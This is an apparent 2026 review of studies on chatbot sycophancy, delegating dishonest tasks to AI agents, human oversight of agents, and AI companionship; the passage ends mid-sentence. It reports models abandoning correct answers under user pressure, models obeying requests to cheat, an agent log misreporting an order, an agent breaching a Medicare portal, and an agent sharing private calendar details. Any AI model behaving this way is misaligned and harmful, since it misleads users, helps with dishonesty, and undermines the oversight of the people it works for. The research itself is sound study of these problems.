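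Users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. They also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so that result needs replication.

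The effects on judgement were weaker than the single-conversation experiments might suggest. Three weeks of affirmation did not detectably change people's intellectual humility or whether they thought themselves better than average. The researchers had deliberately chosen topics on which affirmation would be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Affirmation made people feel understood. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support than the neutral one (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more recognition of the user's strengths (0.73), but no more useful information. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

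### Training a model to be warm

Sycophancy can also be a side effect of making a model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

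Across questions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. On medical questions alone, it was 8.6 points higher. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

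The researchers tested several other explanations, including general damage from training and shorter replies. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

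The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so training on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to warmth training, but it was smaller and less consistent.

The researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. Rewriting replies to be more validating may have taught the models to agree, which is close to teaching sycophancy directly. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a common way of making models warm also makes them sycophantic, but they don't show that a warm model has to be sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether training on examples of warm but honest disagreement would avoid the problem.

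### Is sycophancy a humanlike feature?

If a humanlike feature is one that leads people to treat a system as a person, sycophancy only partly qualifies. Affirmation changed people's judgement just as much when its wording was machinelike or when they thought no person was involved. In the number game, a few even numbers were enough to change it. Sycophancy therefore looks like a separate channel for effects on judgement, and counting the results of Cheng and colleagues as effects of humanlike design would be a mistake.

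Effects on relationships are different. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, the tone was the same in every condition, yet the chatbot that took people's side gave them more of the support they would normally want from friends and family. Affirmation worked there much as a humanlike feature would, even though it changed the content, not the style.

Calling sycophancy a training outcome is compatible with either description, because it explains where the behaviour comes from, not how it affects people. Training on users' approval can produce sycophancy, and so can training for warmth. In the second case, making a chatbot more humanlike affects users' judgement indirectly, by making the chatbot more agreeable. An experiment that varies only the wording and holds the content fixed will miss this indirect effect. Comparing two finished products will capture it, but can't show how much of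 the difference comes from warmth alone.

The warm models kept most of their scores on standard capability tests, so sycophancy is also distinct from the capability those tests measure. None of these experiments tested agentic features, because the chatbots gave advice and left people to act on it.

### From GPT-4o to the models of 2026

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to Frantzi and colleagues, the company said the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that the model tended to validate doubts, fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions in ways OpenAI had not intended. Frantzi and colleagues also found sycophancy in an earlier version of GPT-4o, from November 2024. When they gave it no position to defend, their AI judge classed 98% of its conversations as sycophantic.

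Newer models still give in when users persist. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. There were 100 arguments about false assumptions and 100 about stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's view as true.

| Model | False assumptions, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
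|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2–8% of cases in which a model didn't give the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, which may have favoured it, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use, since few people would argue for 25 turns about a test topic such as how traffic lights detect cars.

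Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave way, so ignorance wasn't the main cause. Greater knowledge alone would not have changed DeepSeek's reply in the argument about traffic lights, because its reasoning already described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, which the reply left out.

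No single score captures how sycophantic a model is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on short moral dilemmas. After a model gave its verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the verdict without offering another. The researchers then subtracted how often the model changed its verdict when it simply had to answer again. These are the increases for four of the models, in percentage points:

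| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly challenges the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The rankings of ten of the models under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Newer models were not consistently better. Sonnet 5 gave way to opinions far more than the older Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Opus 5 hardly gave way.

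Changing an answer can also be the right response, so counting only changed answers would hide the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure, and it corrected far more wrong answers than it abandoned right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any new working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

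Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, connected such scores to real users. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

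About 200 people then discussed policies such as a four-day week with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Those who used it were more likely to become less confident in their opinions than those who used the ordinary version. But which version people used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate effects.

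People rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. A company would therefore have gained little approval by making this model more flattering, but would have lost some by making it as frank as the objective version.

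## Delegating tasks to AI agents

The most detailed evidence on how delegating to machines changes people's behaviour concerns cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four studies, on whether people request more dishonesty when a machine will carry it out and whether machines obey such requests more readily than people do.

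### Vague instructions and more cheating

Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research has linked behaviour in this task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

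In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. There were three ways of instructing the machine:

- **Explicit rules:** for each of the six possible rolls, the participant stated which number the machine should report. A cheat had to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- **Example data:** the participant trained the machine on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
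- **A high-level goal:** the participant turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of machine they had. The two studies had nearly identical results.

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
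| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on example data | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral cost of cheating. People like to think of themselves as honest, and someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the machine should get it. But honesty also fell by 20 points when participants had to spell out the lie in explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vague instructions can't explain that drop, so having a machine make the report may itself reduce honesty. Answers to questions about guilt and other moral emotions at the end of each study showed no clear pattern, so the moral-cost explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

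Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the actual 15%. Random choices would also have put only 14% of people at the setting for maximum profit, but between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Goals clearly led to more cheating than rules did, though 15% may understate how many people meant to be honest.

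The machines in these two studies were simple programs with almost no skill. Letting a machine choose the means changed people's behaviour a great deal, even though it made the machine no more capable. The studies are therefore good evidence for the large-effects version of the claim for agentic features. They can't show that the effect is specific to machines, because neither study had people set a dial for a human agent.

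### Instructions in plain language

People can instruct a chatbot and a person in the same words, which allows a fairer comparison. In the third study, 390 people each wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Their requests to humans and to chatbots did not differ reliably.

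The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. This time they did intend machines to cheat slightly more, declaring 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Independent readers saw no difference between the instructions for machines and those for humans in either study.

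The agents' behaviour differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to other participants, who could earn a bonus by following them. Both nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. The table shows how often they obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax return | 26% | 61% |

In both tasks, GPT-4 cheated to the full extent more than twice as often as people did. The pattern was the same when the researchers swapped the instructions given to people and to GPT-4, so differences in wording don't explain it.

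When told to declare no income in the tax task, though, GPT-4 refused outright as often as people did, declaring the full amount 35% of the time. But 39% of people compromised by declaring part of the income, while GPT-4 did so only 4% of the time.

Delegating to machines could therefore increase dishonesty even if people asked for no more dishonesty from machines than from each other. More of the dishonest requests would succeed, and people would probably delegate more often because machines are cheap and always available. People may also choose agents for their dishonesty. In a further experiment, participants who saw agents' past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

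### Guardrails

Köbis and colleagues tested whether a reminder would stop four models from cheating. Without one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The reminder was a general appeal to fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, or a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put it either in the system instructions, which a developer writes once for all users, or at the end of the user's message.

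The ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped the three newer models from cheating in most cases, while GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to all six versions. This is a problem for developers, who can't write a separate ban for every way of cheating and attach it to every message.

Another option is to let people choose not to delegate. After trying all the arrangements, 74% of participants in both plain-language studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

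These models are now old, and newer ones differ widely from each other. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put AI agents in teams with a teammate that was honest, deviant or silent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with a deviant one. The rates aren't comparable with those of Köbis and colleagues because the task was different, but they suggest that obedience to dishonest requests varies between models and depends a lot on how a company trains its model.

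### Who gets the blame

Someone who uses an agent to do wrong may also hope that others will blame the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money, then rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. Versions of the story differed in how much the user had decided.

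| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User sets the goal, AI picks the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI picks both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Observers put far less blame on a user who asks an AI agent only for money than on one who asks it for a hack. They therefore seem to accept, at least in part, that a vague goal excuses the user. Giving the AI more independence made almost no further difference to the blame.

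But only the user in the first version ordered a crime, so people might have judged the two users differently even if the hacker had been an employee instead of an AI. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, with an AI giving the order and a person carrying out the hack. Participants then saw the person as the main cause, whether or not the AI had specified the method. People apparently hold a human to a higher standard than a machine that makes the same choice. Adding the AI's developer to the story made the user seem less of a cause, but it did not have this effect for the AI.

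*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that seem at first to contradict these. Participants considered a bank employee who processes loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody can tell which member caused it. Across four studies with 1,801 people, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they had to imagine being the employee.

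Perceived autonomy may reconcile the two sets of results. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI teammate as having less freedom to choose, and that this perception, rather than their views of the AI's mind, statistically accounted for the extra responsibility they placed on the human. In both sets of experiments, people held responsible whoever seemed to have had a real choice. If perceived autonomy is the explanation, users will find it easier to shift blame onto agents as agents visibly make more decisions, and giving an agent a more humanlike manner may matter less. However, both sets used written stories, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

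Feeling responsible is different from judging who is responsible. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of controlling the outcomes of commands they give to a computer. The paper measured this feeling separately from considered judgements, so someone could accept responsibility when asked but not feel it while delegating.

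### Catching an agent's mistakes

A common remedy is to have a person check the agent's work, but this helps only if the person notices the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only the basics.

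Participants fixed the hidden defects in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. When they found one, they had spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

Programming skill made a detectable difference to how many defects people found, but experience with AI agents did not. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

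Seeing the agent fail did not make people more careful overall. They caught 39% of hidden defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. A failure may have had a brief effect, since people caught half of the defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, that difference could easily shrink in a larger study. The experiment also didn't have people check a colleague's code, so it can't show that agents' code is harder to check than people's.

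Passing a test can tempt people to stop checking an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Developers also oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and watching it as it works, none of which the experiment included.

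Better displays of what an agent has done might help, but the results so far are mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible steps. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company gave it several errands. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Another was to order a pizza. For one participant, whose order included garlic puffs and fries, the agent's log listed three items when the basket held two, and the participant believed the log.

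The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A study this small could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence suggests that clearer explanations can also make people trust an agent more when it is wrong.

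People can dislike an agent's independence even when its work is good. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent five tasks, including sending an email. Most thought the email was adequate or good, yet all 20 said the riskiest part was that the agent had not asked for confirmation first. The paper calls this mixture of satisfaction and discomfort "delegation regret". The students objected to an agentic feature, acting without confirmation, so a more skilful agent wouldn't necessarily remove their discomfort. However, the study had no comparison group whose agent asked first, so it doesn't show how much a confirmation step would have helped.

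### What happens to skill

If programming skill helps people catch an agent's mistakes, it matters whether delegating weakens that skill. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that her coding was "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI. The best experiments on this question involve chat tutors rather than agents.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials of how AI use affects people's skills. In one randomised trial, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

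The obvious difference is that people in the second trial did the work themselves. If that explains the results, an agent that does a whole task should be worse for learning than one that comments on the user's attempt. But the trials also differed in subject, length and participants, and nobody in either trial handed a long task to an agent.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) explores the longer run with a mathematical model. It compares a person who delegates with an identical person who never uses AI. If θ (theta) stands for skill on a scale from 0 to 1, the second person's loss from imperfect work is

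loss = (1 − θ)²

so someone whose skill grows from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts their loss from 0.25 to 0.09. A person who is less skilled than the AI system does better at first by delegating. But delegating can also leave them with less skill later on, and after a certain point the person who never delegated may do better from then on. Someone who starts out at least as skilled as the AI gains nothing even at the beginning.

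The model shows that a tool can help every day for a while and still leave its user worse off. It doesn't show that this happens to real programmers, or how soon. It also leaves out people who are happy to lose a skill they no longer need, as most drivers are with map reading.

### How long agents work alone

Companies' records show how much independence people give agents outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The main measure is the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

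The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks matter as well as the model's skill. The number of users was also growing fast, so some of the change may come from a shift in who was using the product.

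As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It is hard to say whether this is better oversight, because the records don't show how many mistakes either group missed.

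*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to make public, shows similar turn lengths but a different pattern of who stops whom.

| Measure | Anthropic | *SWE-chat* |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Longest one in a thousand | Over 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5–9% | 3.5–5.2% |
| Who stops the work more often | The agent, to ask a question | The user |

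In the public sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users corrected it or complained after about 46% of prompts, so most of their oversight came after the agent had finished. The two sources cover different users and define their measures somewhat differently. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify sessions because its researchers couldn't read them under privacy rules.

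People still make most of the large decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, with about 12 for users who knew the subject well and 5 for novices.

This division of labour resembles the dial in the cheating experiments, which let people set a goal and leave the machine to work out how to reach it. Writing code seldom offers an obvious reward for lying, but as people start using agents for expenses, sales or taxes, they will more often be in the situation where participants requested dishonesty most.

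Long periods of independent work are still unusual. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the past 28 days, compared with 17.3% among business accounts. These figures understate how many people encounter some agentic features, because ChatGPT also used tools in 21.9% of its turns.

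Agent use was much heavier inside OpenAI, where the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. The heaviest 1% had about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible because many agents run at once. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the gap to access to files, managers' expectations and shared know-how. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited free use and work on AI, so other workplaces may never use agents as much.

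Experiments show that agents can already work alone for longer than most people let them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five AI agents each chose a research question and drafted a paper, working for 6.5 to 11.7 hours without asking permission or receiving advice. They sometimes misread their instructions. In three runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds.

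### Granting autonomy in stages

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, though this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Agents have already caused harm outside the tasks their users gave them. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

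One approach is to supervise an AI system closely at first and relax the supervision as the system proves reliable. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind that Utah began in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

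The pilot clearly separates what the system is allowed to do from how skilled it is, because the same system could become more independent without getting better at medicine. It also limits the damage from a mistake, since the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. The later stages depend on doctors spotting errors in decisions that look reasonable, which people found hard in the oversight experiments. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct prescriptions may also check the next one less closely. Mixing in some deliberately wrong prescriptions would be one way to test this.

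### An agent with a phone number

Coding agents mostly stay inside a work tool, but agents can also become part of their users' social lives. Borges and Gill argue that an agent's place among its user's contacts matters more than how it looks or sounds, including chat-window cues such as a displayed name or a typing indicator. A phone number puts the agent in the same list as friends and relatives. In a group chat, the user can watch other people joke with it, thank it or take offence at it.

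In their view, no single feature is enough to make an agent seem like a social being, but several together can be. People then bring a whole set of expectations to the agent, such as expecting it to remember birthdays. Borges thinks his view of Liv, the agent he built, changed mainly when his friends began treating it as a member of the group.

If the proposal is right, it would connect the humanlike and agentic halves of the claim and complicate responsibility. Members of Borges's groups couldn't tell whether Liv was following a request or a standing instruction, or acting unprompted. Its owner could therefore say "that was Liv, not me", much as someone who turned a dial towards profit can blame the machine. Liv also told one group about a family call in Borges's calendar without his specific authorisation. Friends who agreed to have an agent in the chat had not necessarily agreed to let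 it store their messages.

Nobody has tested the proposal in a controlled experiment. None of the 12 group members who answered Borges's questions called Liv just a tool without qualification, but they were his friends, and he sorted their answers himself. One called Liv "still a bot" and also agreed it was "one of us", which fits a gradual change in attitude at least as well as a switch between categories.

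Borges's comparisons between Liv and an ordinary chatbot also mix identity with the ability to act. He asked both, running on the same underlying model, to help rename a newsletter. The chatbot suggested names but couldn't check which web addresses were available, while Liv checked and bought one. This difference came from Liv's tools and permission to spend money, though Borges and Gill count it as a difference in identity. A phone number affects both identity and ability, since it makes an agent look like a contact and lets it call a restaurant.

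A proper test would give two groups the same agent with the same tools, but present it to one group as a named contact in their chats and to the other as a function inside an app. Borges and Gill say their main distinction would be in doubt if people talked about an agent as a social being just as often when it had no phone number and belonged to no group. The closest evidence they cite is a 2026 study by Johnson and colleagues, in which making an AI participant more prominent in a group discussion affected whether people treated it as a social actor. One person felt bad about ignoring it. But the researchers formed the groups for the study, so the agent was not part of anyone's existing friendships.

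## Surveys and chat records of companion users

Surveys and chat records cover people who chose to talk to chatbots, often for much longer than a month, unlike the month-long trials, in which researchers paid participants to do so. These sources are good evidence of how many people turn to AI for company and what they talk about, but much weaker evidence of how doing so affects them.

### How many people use AI for company

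Before their British trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked its 2,028 participants about their past use of AI. In the previous year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues also report that 68% used general-purpose assistants and 5% used products designed for companionship, but they don't make clear what these are percentages of.

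According to a caption in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run the trial, the percentages are shares of the people who reported any use of this kind, and each person could name several products. So roughly 22% of the whole sample had used an assistant for company or support, and fewer than 2% had used a companion app for this.

Other surveys give very different figures. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025, while Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) covers people in the UK aged 18 to 24. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026. Two Pew charts, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), break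 down the answers by purpose and age. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's findings on teenagers.

| Group | Use of AI | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | About 20% | Pew Research Center |
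| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Silberling |
| US teenagers | Casual conversation | 16% | Silberling |
| UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
| UK adults | Any interaction with an AI companion, ever | 20% | Enock and Margetts |
| UK, aged 18–24 | Any interaction with an AI companion, ever | About 80% | Autonomy |

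Much of the spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. Saying that you use a chatbot "for companionship" is close to admitting that you are lonely, while anyone who once spent ten minutes chatting with a fictional character can say they have interacted with an AI companion. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 31% of those who had tried a companion had done so only once or twice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites similar contradictions among surveys of American teenagers. In one, 52% regularly used AI for companionship, while in another only 13% used it for emotional support.

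The samples also differ. Kirk and colleagues, like Enock and Margetts, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its members probably use AI more than most people do. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of people in the UK in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Pew recruits its panel at random, so its figures better represent the whole country. About half of American adults never use chatbots, which means that among those who do, roughly 8% use them for companionship and 20% for emotional support.

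Counting conversations instead of people gives an even lower figure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, personal advice or companionship. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, 31% of weekly chatbot users used one for personal or emotional support at least occasionally. Both figures can be right, because someone who asks about spreadsheets every day and about a quarrel with their sister once a month counts toward the survey's 31%, even though very few of their conversations are personal.

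### Assistants as companions

Most AI companionship seems to take place in products that are not sold as companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI socially. Of these, 75% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, 20% a dedicated app such as Replika, and 5% an AI system inside a social media platform. They spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companion.

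The two kinds of product also serve similar purposes. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes overlapping uses among 101 regular users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying how people come to treat assistants as companions. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people start using a general-purpose chatbot for social and emotional support within a few days, often without intending to.

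People may confide in an assistant because its ordinary manner is already humanlike enough, even without an avatar or a romantic storyline. Or they may confide in whatever useful tool they already have open, in which case they come to the chatbot for its capability and its manner matters only later, if at all. The surveys can't separate these explanations because every popular assistant is both useful and fluent.

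Surveys show that most users encounter fairly modest humanlike features. Among weekly users in the survey by Enock and Margetts, 87% mainly received replies as text and 75% did not usually change the chatbot's tone. Only 5% said their conversations felt completely human-like, while 45% chose "slightly" and 36% "moderately". If a chatbot's default manner has an effect, it therefore reaches far more people than the personas some users set up.

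People's reasons for using chatbots vary with age, gender and education. The odds of using one for personal support fell by about 26% with each decade of age and were about a third lower among men, but men had 51% higher odds of using one for role play. People with degrees were more likely to use chatbots for practical tasks and planning, but no more likely to use them for any of the social purposes.

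Autonomy estimates that 68 million people use dedicated English-language companion apps each month, and 16 million use them each day. Researchers have also studied these users more closely than they have studied people who confide in assistants.

### What Character.AI users talk about

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of companion users to combine a survey with real conversations. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

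The share of survey respondents who used chatbots for companionship depends on the measure. 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the characters. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship.

The higher figures may overstate companionship. Asking people to describe their "relationship" with a chatbot invites social answers. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions and romantic or intimate role play in 68%, but the site is made for storytelling, so a plea for comfort may be part of a story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that role play can look like companionship. But people who use the site mainly for entertainment can still become attached to a character, so the 12% figure for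 companionship as a main purpose may be too low.

### Companionship and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being scores. This held for all three measures of companionship use after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensively people had used the site.

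| Measure of companionship | Difference in well-being | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main purpose | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| Described a chatbot as a companion | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Larger share of companionship in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

The paper calls these figures standardised, but judging by the rest of the model, they seem to be points on the questionnaire's own scale, which appears to run from one to seven. If so, people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than the others.

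Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being (by 0.27 for each unit of intensity), though not in the analysis of donated chats. The intensity questionnaire covered how much chatbots were part of users' routines and whether users were proud of using them, so it partly measured enthusiasm.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users. It would be easy to conclude that companionship users felt worse the more they used chatbots, but the coefficients imply something milder:

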